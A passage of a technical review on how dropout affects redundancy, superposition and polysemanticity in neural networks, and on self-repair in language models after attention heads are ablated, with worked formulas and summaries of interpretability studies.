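Removing one unit at a time can't show whether a network has two copies of a function or twenty. Morcos and colleagues also removed units in random order until none were left, and plotted accuracy against the fraction removed. They used this cumulative ablation to test their idea that dropout encourages only as many copies as a network needs to withstand the dropout rate used in training.

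If a function has $k$ copies and a fraction $a$ of all units is missing, the chance that every copy is missing is about $a^k$. With three copies, this chance is 3% when 30% of the units are missing, 22% at 60% and 51% at 80%. A network with just enough copies for a dropout rate of 0.3 should therefore perform well until about 30% of its units are missing, and deteriorate beyond that.

Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They trained some on the true labels and others on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated quickly, as expected. Those trained on true labels were much more robust, and about equally so at all three dropout rates.

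Morcos and colleagues concluded that dropout doesn't prevent networks from relying on single units once the fraction of units removed exceeds the dropout rate used in training. Their evidence comes mainly from networks trained on shuffled labels. For networks trained on true labels, tripling the dropout rate made no visible difference to robustness, which suggests that most of the robustness came from something else. They don't mention a network trained without dropout in this comparison, so the comparison can't show how much dropout contributed.

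The other source may be generalization, meaning good performance on new data. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalized best withstood cumulative ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across another 192 networks with different learning rates and batch sizes, the rank correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914. Dropout reduces overfitting, so it could make a network more robust indirectly, even if it did not encourage copies.

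Batch normalization reduced reliance on single channels more clearly than dropout did. It made channels less selective, but each one carried more information about an image's class. For example, a channel that responds at a different level to each of ten classes has a low selectivity index, but its activity narrows down the class better than the activity of a channel that responds only to cats. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all of AlexNet's convolutional layers and also found less damage to the worst-hit class. In their case, overall accuracy stayed about the same.

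### Dropping the most important units more often

Ordinary dropout treats all the units in a layer alike. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Dropout*, instead dropped the neurons that contributed most to the correct answer more often. For each image, they traced the evidence for the correct class back through the network, which gives each neuron $j$ a share $e_j$ of the total, with the shares in a layer adding up to 1. In a layer of $N$ neurons with a base keep probability $r$, neuron $j$ stays in place with probability

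$$r_j = 1 - \frac{(1-r)(N-1)\,e_j}{\big((1-r)N-1\big)\,e_j + r}$$

With ten neurons and $r = 0.5$, a neuron with an average share of 0.1 stays half the time. A neuron with a share of 0.05 stays 68% of the time, one with a share of 0.3 stays 21%, and one that supplied all the evidence would never stay.

The method spread the evidence more widely than ordinary dropout did. In a layer of 2,048 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, the largest share of the evidence held by any one neuron fell from 0.011 to 0.003. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the average number of active neurons rose from 453 to 943. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.1% to 81.9%. Zunino and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks, both at random and starting with the most important. The probability assigned to the correct class fell more slowly with the method than with ordinary dropout,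 no dropout, or a dropout rate that increased during training.

This is good evidence that stronger pressure on important units produces more redundancy, since the networks compared had the same architecture and Zunino and colleagues averaged over five networks of each kind. They describe the resulting neurons as less specialized, but they measured how evenly the evidence is spread across neurons, and it would also be spread evenly across a layer of identical, highly selective detectors.

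### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Removing units reveals redundancy only indirectly, through the damage it causes. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy from the neurons' activity, with a method that sorts the information in a group of neurons into three kinds. Information is redundant if several neurons each supply it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from several neurons together. In the simplest case, two neurons carry one bit (a value of 0 or 1) about a target.

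| The two neurons | Bits from the first alone | Bits from the second alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| One copies the target, the other is constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| One is random, the other shows whether it differs from the target | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

In general, the information $I$ that neurons $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about a target $Y$ splits into a redundant part $R$, unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$, and a synergistic part $S$:

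$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the method needs an additional definition of redundancy, and a different definition can give different amounts.

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on two tasks with two input bits. In the COPY task, the network outputs the first bit and ignores the second. In the XOR task, it outputs whether the two bits differ, which can't be determined from either bit alone. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and calculated the information that pairs of neurons in one layer carry about the state of the next. Redundancy in the hidden layers rose with dropout on both tasks. On COPY, the networks also passed on less information about the second bit.

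Proca and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with either the most or the least synergistic, to test whether the extra redundancy protected the networks. On the COPY task, networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone. On the XOR task, dropout helped when the least synergistic neurons were removed first, but performance still fell quickly when the most synergistic neurons were removed first.

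Synergy is close to co-adaptation, so the XOR result suggests that dropout reduces co-adaptation where the task allows it but leaves much of it where the task requires combining inputs. If that also holds in larger networks, skills that combine several sources of information should stay fragile even under dropout. But the XOR result is weak evidence for this, because the networks had only twenty hidden neurons and four possible inputs.

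### Redundancy that hardly depends on dropout

In large image classifiers, the amount of dropout can make almost no difference to redundancy. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues studied the second-to-last layer of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a linear classifier for a new task on a random subset of the layer's neurons and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. They measured redundancy as the fraction of neurons they could discard while keeping 90% of the full accuracy.

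A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer. The layer's redundancy was 0.90 for recognising CIFAR-10 classes, so a new classifier needed only about 200 randomly chosen neurons. For telling 102 kinds of flowers apart, redundancy was only 0.20. Nanda and colleagues then trained the network at dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8. They expected higher rates to increase redundancy, but the rate had almost no effect. An explicit penalty on correlated neurons made no clear difference either. The training data, the training objective and the width of the layer mattered more. When the layer had only eight neurons, a new classifier needed nearly all of them.

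Nanda and colleagues explain this by proposing that a wide layer doesn't use all the dimensions available to it. If the activity of 2,048 neurons varies mainly along a few hundred directions, and each neuron responds to a different mixture of them, then a few hundred random neurons are enough to recover nearly everything. They support this explanation with the finding that a sufficiently large random subset of neurons did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions along which the layer's activity varies most. This kind of redundancy doesn't require duplicate neurons or dropout, so it may be one reason redundancy persists in models trained without dropout, although they tested only image models.

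This result conflicts less with that of Zhou and colleagues than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues removed a channel and left the rest of the network unchanged, which measured how much the network relied on that channel. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every subset of neurons, which measured what information was still available. If a layer varies along only two directions, any two neurons that mix those directions in different proportions contain all of the layer's information, and a new classifier can use it. The network's original output weights, which were fitted to all 2,048 neurons, may still fail when given only those two. Dropout could therefore change how heavily a network relies on particular neurons without changing how much information a random subset contains.

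The second measure is more worrying for anyone who wants to delete a skill, because it implies that retraining the output layer may recover what ablation seemed to remove. As Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy, similar to the class-level damage in AlexNet.

Dropout can still affect whether neurons are copies. *RED* (Yvinec, Cord and colleagues, 2021) compressed networks by merging identical neurons. Two neurons with the same incoming weights always have the same output, so one neuron can replace both if its outgoing weights are the sum of theirs. Exact copies don't occur in a trained network, so the method first rounds each weight to the nearest peak in its layer's weight distribution. After rounding, merging identical neurons removed 58% of the parameters of a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. Merging similar neurons as well raised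 this to 78%, and a final step that simplifies the convolutions raised it to 85%.

Yvinec and colleagues expected dropout to reduce the number of duplicate neurons, because it is supposed to make better use of a network's weights. They retrained the network with different dropout rates on its last layer, ten times for each rate. Merging identical neurons instead removed considerably more parameters on average when they used dropout, though the results varied widely between runs. The effect was smaller once they also merged similar neurons, and it disappeared after the final step. The initial increase fits the condensation that Zhang and Xu found in smaller networks, where dropout made neurons line up in a few directions. That the effect later disappeared suggests that dropout mostly made near-copies more alike, and that the network would have been about as compressible without it.

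### Clusters of similar neurons

Some experiments seem to show that dropout makes networks more modular, which would help anyone who wants to remove one function at a time. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that networks trained with dropout divided into clusters more cleanly than networks trained without it. For a given data set, with or without pruning, there was essentially no overlap between the two groups on this measure. The paper also gives a reason to expect the opposite result. If any neuron may disappear, later neurons should draw on many earlier ones, and the connections should become more evenly spread.

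Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, give a fuller account. They treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the links. An algorithm divided the neurons into twelve clusters $X_1, \ldots, X_{12}$, and the quality of the division was

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{link strength from } X_i \text{ to other clusters}}{\text{total link strength of the neurons in } X_i}$$

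A low value means that most of the link strength is inside the clusters. To check that low values weren't merely due to a few large weights, they also compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

In fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, a dropout rate of 0.5 lowered the n-cut both in absolute terms and relative to the shuffled versions. All the networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, so dropout changed their internal arrangement with little effect on their performance. The result was weaker in VGG-16, a larger convolutional network. When trained on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 was usually more clusterable than its shuffled versions only if Filan and colleagues used both dropout and pruning.

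Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped neurons in the same layer by how similarly they behave, using four measures of similarity. The two input-based measures capture whether two neurons are active on the same images and whether they are sensitive to the same changes in an image. The two effect-based measures capture whether two neurons influence the same outputs and whether the effect of one on the loss depends on the other. For each measure, they looked for the division into clusters with the highest modularity score, which is the share of all similarity that falls within clusters minus the share expected by chance.

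Dropout raised this score dramatically, while penalties on weight size had smaller effects. Duplicate neurons alone can produce such a rise. If a layer consists of two equal groups, with identical neurons within each group and no similarity between them, all the similarity falls within clusters. Half of it would do so by chance, so the score is 0.5. A layer in which every neuron is equally unlike all the others scores about 0. Proca and colleagues interpret the rise under dropout as a sign of redundancy.

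The modularity score measures how alike the neurons in a cluster are, but whether a function can be removed separately depends on how many functions use the cluster. Imagine a digit classifier in which one cluster of neurons detects a closed loop in the lower half of the image and another detects one in the upper half. The neurons in each cluster are copies, so the layer gets a high modularity score. But a 6 has a lower loop, a 9 has an upper loop, and an 8 has both. Removing the lower-loop cluster therefore damages recognition of both 6 and 8, and no cluster can be removed to delete 8 alone.

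In real networks, Lange and colleagues found that the two measures based on inputs usually produced similar clusters, as did the two based on effects, but the input-based clusters had little in common with the effect-based ones. In the digit example, lower-loop neurons and neurons that detect a long curve on the left respond to different images, yet both support the answer 6. Grouping neurons by what they respond to will therefore often give a different set from grouping them by what they affect, and a researcher who wants to delete a skill needs the second set.

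Clusters can still have some relation to function. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one task, both digits belonged to the same class, so either half gave the answer. In the other, the answer was the last digit of their sum, which favors processing the halves separately. Networks trained on the sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions, though not in absolute terms. Some of the clustering may therefore come from parts of the network that work independently. However, dropout also raised clusterability on ordinary digits, which have no separate halves to process.

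If dropout does produce groups of near-copies, the copies take up neurons that could have represented something else. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes this as the reason dropout reduced the number of features in small networks by up to half.

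## Whether dropout makes units carry more features or fewer

For a feature to survive the loss of any one unit, several units must represent it. If the layer doesn't grow, each unit then has to represent more features, so dropout should make units more polysemantic. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found fewer interpretable channels in AlexNet under dropout. But in the toy models built to study superposition, dropout usually reduces it.

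Measuring polysemanticity and superposition separately resolves part of the conflict. Suppose a layer of $n$ units stores $M$ features and each feature occupies $k$ units. The average unit then responds to $kM/n$ features, which measures polysemanticity. Superposition depends on $M/n$, the ratio of features to units, and is unavoidable when this ratio exceeds 1. Dropout could both raise $k$ and lower $M$. For example, suppose eight units initially store eight features on one unit each, so the average unit responds to one feature. If dropout changes this to four features on two units each, the average unit still responds to one feature. If the four features occupy four units each, it responds to two.

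Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Rotating both by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. They therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and a decoder can still recover the features, not by what single units respond to.

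### The ReLU model with dropout

Most of the toy-model evidence uses a small autoencoder from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its inputs are artificial features $x_i$, each of which is 0 most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes $M$ features into $n$ hidden units and reconstructs them with the same weights. Dropout acts on the hidden units, between the two steps:

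$$h = Wx, \qquad \tilde h_j = \frac{m_j}{r}\,h_j, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top \tilde h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, and the loss weights the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance. Without dropout, a network whose features are often active stores only the $n$ most important ones. When features are rare, they are seldom active at the same time, and the network stores more of them in overlapping directions. Two units can then store five features, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

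In informal experiments with a dropout rate of 0.4, models with two units never arranged five features in a pentagon. They stored at most four features, in two pairs of opposite directions, with each pair lying along one unit. Dropout also reduced superposition in larger models, with twenty features and five units, when features were rare. Dropout made reconstructions worse, but this doesn't fully explain the reduction, because networks trained without dropout to the same error still had much more superposition. However, when features were often active and differed in importance, dropout led the network to store less important features weakly, in overlapping directions, instead of leaving them out.

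One suggested explanation is that a feature on $k$ units escapes dropout entirely with probability only $r^k$, which at $r = 0.6$ is 60% for one unit and 13% for four. But each loss also matters less when there are four units, and the variance of the feature's own reading falls as $1/k$. The extra cost of overlap is in the readings of the other features. If feature $a$ alone is active, with value 1, the variance that dropout adds to all the readings together, before the ReLU, is

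$$\frac{1-r}{r}\sum_j W_{ja}^2 \sum_i W_{ji}^2$$

When $M$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over the units, the inner sum is $M/n$ for every unit and the total is $\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{M}{n}$. This total does not depend on how many units each feature uses. Spreading a feature over more units only moves noise from its own reading to the readings of features that share those units, whereas storing more features increases the total. With five units and $r = 0.6$, the total is 0.67 for five features and 2.67 for twenty. At this stage, dropout therefore penalizes superposition but neither penalizes nor rewards polysemanticity.

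The ReLU changes this somewhat because it removes negative readings, which is why opposite pairs do well. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored in one unit, with directions 1 and −1, each active (with value 1) with probability $p$. The network reads either feature correctly when it is alone and misses both when they are active together, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of $p$, so the pair is better by $p(1-2p)$. With dropout, no bias and the best weights, the difference becomes $r\,p(1-2p)$. Dropout therefore reduces the pair's advantage, but the pair is still better whenever $p$ is below one half. A pentagon is more vulnerable, because losing either unit flattens it onto a line, where at least two of the five features point the same way and the ReLU can't tell them apart.

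Some of the measured reduction may be an artefact of the measure. Elhage and colleagues measure superposition by the dimensions per feature, $n / \sum_{j,i} W_{ji}^2$, which assumes that every stored direction has length 1. With dropout that rescales the surviving units, the best squared length for a feature on one unit is $r$. The measure therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.83 for opposite pairs at $r = 0.6$, although the network stores as many features as before. The loss of the pentagon doesn't depend on this measure.

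### Which way the features point

In the ReLU model without dropout, it makes little sense to ask whether a hidden unit is polysemantic. As in the linear networks of Mianjy and colleagues, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output, so the network is equally likely to end up in any orientation. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing makes the units' directions special. Dropout makes them special because it removes units rather than arbitrary directions.

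In experiments with rare, equally important features, the directions in which features were stored depended on the dropout rate, with at least three regimes. Without dropout, all directions were equally common. At low rates, the directions avoided the units' axes, so features were shared between units. At rates above about 0.5, they lined up with the axes instead. The opposite pairs described above had already lined up at 0.4, so the boundary probably varies with the set-up. The effect was weak or absent when features were often active.

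A small calculation partly explains the low-rate regime. Two units represent two features, only one of which is active at a time, with no bias and the best weights for $r = 0.5$. The expected error is 0.5 if each feature has its own unit and 0.43 if both features are rotated by 45 degrees so that they share the units. Sharing helps because half of the false readings are negative and the ReLU removes them. But if the two units hold four features in opposite pairs, the error is 0.5 in both orientations, because each negative false reading comes with a positive one on the opposite feature. The calculation doesn't explain why the features line up at high rates, and I know of no good explanation.

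### Redundancy as error correction

The argument that dropout makes units more polysemantic comes from coding theory. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a layer as a channel with information capacity $C$, and dropout as noise that erases part of the information. If layers use their full capacity with no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction $1-r$ of what is left, and about $C\,r^N$ remains after $N$ layers. A redundant code lets each layer repair the losses of the one before, so about $C\,r$ can get through however many layers there are. With $r = 0.8$ and five layers, that is 80% of the capacity with a redundant code and 33% without one.

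Marshall and Kirchner argue that such a code spreads each input over many neurons and so discourages neurons with a single meaning. But redundancy alone doesn't require this, since the copies can all be selective for the same feature. Features have to share units once $kM$ exceeds $n$, because there are then more copies than units. The theory is also consistent with the toy models in implying that a layer under dropout should be able to carry less, whatever its units look like, since even the best code loses a fraction $1-r$ of the capacity.

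Their experiments support the redundancy more than the polysemanticity. They trained an image autoencoder on CIFAR-10 at several dropout rates and measured how many directions the variance of each layer's activity was spread over. Higher rates generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions, as expected of a redundant code, but a layer of exact copies, each with a single meaning, would show the same concentration. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the variance was spread over more directions, which suggests less redundancy. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) nevertheless extends the argument to language models, assuming that their polysemantic codes make them robust to dropout.

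### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tests how dropout affects the number of features in networks that were not designed around known feature directions. The networks had one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons and learned three parity tasks. Each input contained twelve bits, four per task, and a signal for which task to do. The correct answer was whether that task's four bits contained an odd number of ones. Dropout rates ran from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

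To count features, the experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the hidden layer's activity from a larger dictionary of directions, using few of them at a time. Let $p_i$ be direction $i$'s share of the total activity in the dictionary. The number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares give $F = 4$. The ratio of $F$ to the number of neurons measures superposition. In toy models with known features, this count had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed directly from the weights.

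As the dropout rate rose, $F$ fell steadily, by up to 50%. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones. To explain this, the paper proposes that copies leave room for fewer features and that the network gives up the less essential ones. The experiment didn't measure how many neurons each feature occupied, and the paper presents the whole analysis as exploratory.

At least two other things can lower the count. Accuracy fell along with $F$, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had failed to learn part of the task. At a dropout rate of 0.9, a layer of 16 neurons has on average 1.6 left to compute a parity, which requires combining several bits. The count can also fall without any feature disappearing. If the four shares change from 0.25 each to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $F$ drops from 4 to 2.6.

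Redundancy alone also shouldn't be expected to raise the feature count. If four neurons always respond together to one feature, their joint activity lies along a single direction, and an ideal sparse autoencoder would count it as one feature.

### Do copies leave less room?

Eight units are enough to test the explanation. The table compares layouts where each feature has its own units with layouts where features share units but keep perpendicular directions. For example, two features can share two units as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, scaled to length 1, and four features can share four units in a similar way. The last two columns give the readings, taken before the ReLU and without rescaling, when one feature is active with value 1 and one of its units is missing.

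| Layout | Features stored | Features per unit | Reading of the active feature | False readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 8 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Two units each, separate | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| Two units each, shared | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | ±0.5 on one other feature |
| Four units each, separate | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | None |
| Four units each, shared | 8 | 4 | 0.75 | ±0.25 on three other features |

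The explanation holds for separate copies, where using two units per feature instead of one halves the number of features. Features that share units can avoid this loss. In the shared layouts, eight features can each use four units without interfering with one another, as long as every unit is present.

The explanation uses the framework of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), in which features compete for a limited total capacity. As Shi and colleagues state it, the capacity of feature $i$ is $\|W_i\|^4 / \sum_l (W_i\cdot W_l)^2$, and the capacities add up to at most the number of units. Any feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, whether it sits on one unit or four, so copies use no extra capacity in this sense. If four features each sit on two units of their own, four directions remain free, one for the difference between each feature's two copies.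 Dropout keeps a network from using those directions because losing one copy creates a difference where there was none, and the network would treat it as another feature.

Whether copying a feature is worthwhile depends on how much the features differ in importance. At $r = 0.5$, the smallest expected squared error for an active feature falls from 1/2 with one unit to 1/3 with two. An ignored feature has an error of 1. Suppose four of the eight features have importance 1 and the other four have importance $I$. Giving each feature one unit results in a total error of $2 + 2I$. Giving each important feature two units and the rest none results in $4/3 + 4I$. Copying gives a lower error only if $I$ is below 1/3. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the threshold falls to 1/19.

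Among the separate layouts, dropout makes a network lose features only if they matter much less than the ones it copies. If all eight features are equally important, the best of these layouts keeps all eight and makes no copies. It isn't obvious which features of three equally structured parity tasks would be dispensable, so the explanation needs more support there. It does fit the milder effect in wide networks, since sixteen units can hold two separate copies of all eight features. But the effect could also be milder because wide networks kept solving the tasks at dropout rates where narrow ones failed. Comparing networks of equal accuracy and counting the neurons that each feature occupies would help distinguish these two explanations.

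## Self-repair in language models after a component is removed

The theory and toy models above attribute robustness to spare copies that keep doing the same thing when one is removed. In trained language models, by contrast, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss when an experimenter ablates an attention head. Researchers first described this self-repair in GPT-2 small, which was trained with dropout, and suspected that dropout caused it. Researchers later observed it in a model trained without dropout.

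### Direct and total effect

Measuring self-repair requires two quantities, and both come from the way a transformer scores the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each component $i$ adds its output $C_i$ to the residual stream. At the end, the model divides the stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length, and compares the result with a direction $w_t$ for each token $t$. The outcome is the token's logit, its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies the token's odds against any other token by about 2.7. Since the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

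$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_i \frac{w_t\cdot C_i}{S} + \text{constant}$$

The term for component $i$ is its direct effect, meaning what it adds to the logit on its own. The total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets every later component respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between what the logit does and what the loss of the head's direct effect (DE) would do alone:

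$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits to the correct token and ablation reduces this to 0. The logit would fall by 2.0 if nothing else changed, but it falls by only 0.8, so self-repair is $-0.8 - (-2.0) = 1.2$.

This is a net figure, because some later heads may fail without the ablated head while others compensate. If the logit fell by 2.5 instead, the formula would give −0.5, which Rushing and Nanda treat as downstream breakage. The formula is also of little use for heads that only prepare information for later heads, because their direct effect is close to zero.

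### Backup heads for a missing name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely error is "John". GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Li and Janson used the same task to compare replacement values.

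The explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven classes. Name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. S-inhibition heads suppress "John", the subject. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary of the finding, when the name movers are ablated, backup name movers start copying the name and the negative name movers lower its logit less.

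One of these responses comes from a head supplying something new, and the other from a head that stops subtracting. Later studies found both in other models and tried to work out how much each contributes to self-repair.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). They ablated one layer at a time, resampling its output from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

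Ablating a layer removes its direct effect and might also break later layers, so McGrath et al. expected the total damage to be at least as large as the loss of the direct effect. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

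Several late MLP layers also responded. They normally lower the leading token's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was removed. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. Early layers didn't fit this pattern because they have large total effects but almost no direct effect. Ablating very late layers leaves few later layers to respond.

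The compensation tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the loss explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers that erased less, so the image of new heads growing describes it poorly.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, because removing a whole attention layer is a large change and prompts about facts or names are a narrow sample of language. They tested GPT-2 models, Llama-7B and several sizes of Pythia, most of them on a million tokens. Because each head matters on few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

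In every model family, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete, and removing a head usually still lowered the correct token's logit on average. Results varied greatly between individual tokens. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

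Overshooting of this kind is easier to explain if the repairing parts were already doing something else, which ablation disturbed, than if they exist to replace the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism could explain such noisy data, and they identified two that contribute.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In Pythia models, attention and MLP layers at the same depth run in parallel, so no other head or neuron can respond to the loss of a last-layer head. Only the final normalization, called LayerNorm, can do so.

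Let $S$ be its scale in the intact model and $S'$ its scale after ablation. If the head affects nothing else, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$, then the first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 logits, or 38% of the head's direct effect, because it applies to the whole logit and not just the head's share.

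The scale tends to shrink because the outputs of different components often point in similar directions. If a head strongly supports the correct token, its output is likely to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output then shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. For another head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token.

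How much of the repair this explains is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda estimate around 30%, but they describe that figure both as a share of the repair and as a share of the head's direct effect. In the worked case, the head contributes 2.0 logits and the repair is 1.2 logits, so 30% of the repair would be 0.36 logits, while 30% of the direct effect would be 0.6 logits, or half of the repair. They also limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they advise reading the average as a sign that the effect exists.

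Normalization multiplies every logit by nearly the same factor, so it can make the model more confident but can't change which token ranks first. If ablation pushes an answer out of first place, normalization won't put it back. This part of self-repair is clearly a by-product, and it would not preserve a skill that someone had tried to delete.

Normalization explains much less of the changes in single compensating units. Ahmad and colleagues tested three of the counterweights in their true-or-false task and found that normalization could account for at most 4.5% of the change in each unit's contribution. Those units went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it as the disturbance grew, and normalization can't cause that reversal because it multiplies contributions by a positive factor.

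### When erasure stops

Self-repair can also come from a later unit that erases part of a head's signal. Suppose the head adds 2.0 to the logit and a later neuron, which reads the head's signal, subtracts 1.2, for a net increase of 0.8. Ablating the head also silences the neuron, so the logit falls by 0.8 and the formula again gives 1.2 of repair, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

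A backup head that writes 0 in the intact model and 1.2 after the ablation would give the same self-repair, but 1.2 of the original 2.0 would survive. A researcher therefore can't tell from the amount of self-repair how much of a function is left. To find out, they have to compare the drop in the logit with the total the model originally wrote in favour of the answer, net of erasure.

Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons in the final MLP layer. When they ablated a head, the neurons that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect that became weaker, which they call anti-erasure. A few neurons accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most important neuron repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Perhaps 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly, but these changes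 largely cancelled out.

The neurons involved in self-repair differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair. So although only a few neurons repair the loss on any one token, pruning a small, fixed set of neurons wouldn't stop self-repair.

Attention heads can erase too. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues explained one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small by a mechanism they named copy suppression. According to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), earlier heads write the predicted name into the residual stream, and the suppression head uses that signal to attend to the same name in the text and lower its logit. Without that signal, the suppression head attends about equally to both names instead of singling out the correct one.

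Ahmad and colleagues tested the indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small with the gradual method from their true-or-false task. They moved the output of the two main name movers in steps from its value for one name to its value for the other. Of the ten later heads in the known circuit, seven responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. The copy-suppression head had a slope of 0.89, about seven times that of any other head. Five of the seven were backup name movers, and their slopes add up to only 0.31. Most of the response therefore seems to come from the copy-suppression head suppressing less, even in the circuit where researchers discovered backup heads.

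It is less clear whether the backup heads also opposed the name movers before the removal. A straight line rules out a switch with a threshold, but it would also fit a backup that starts at zero and supplies a fixed share of whatever is missing. The evidence for prior opposition is better in the true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues feature four counterweights, one per model, and the counterweights' fitted lines are still below zero when the main signal is absent. These units support the correct answer only once the signal is reversed, so deleting it weakens their opposition but doesn't turn them into substitutes.

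### Heads that take over

Gupta and colleagues measured all of these responses together on the indirect-object task. They ablated retrieval heads, a group similar to the name movers, and recorded the change in logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's). They divided the repair into weaker copy suppression, changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalization.

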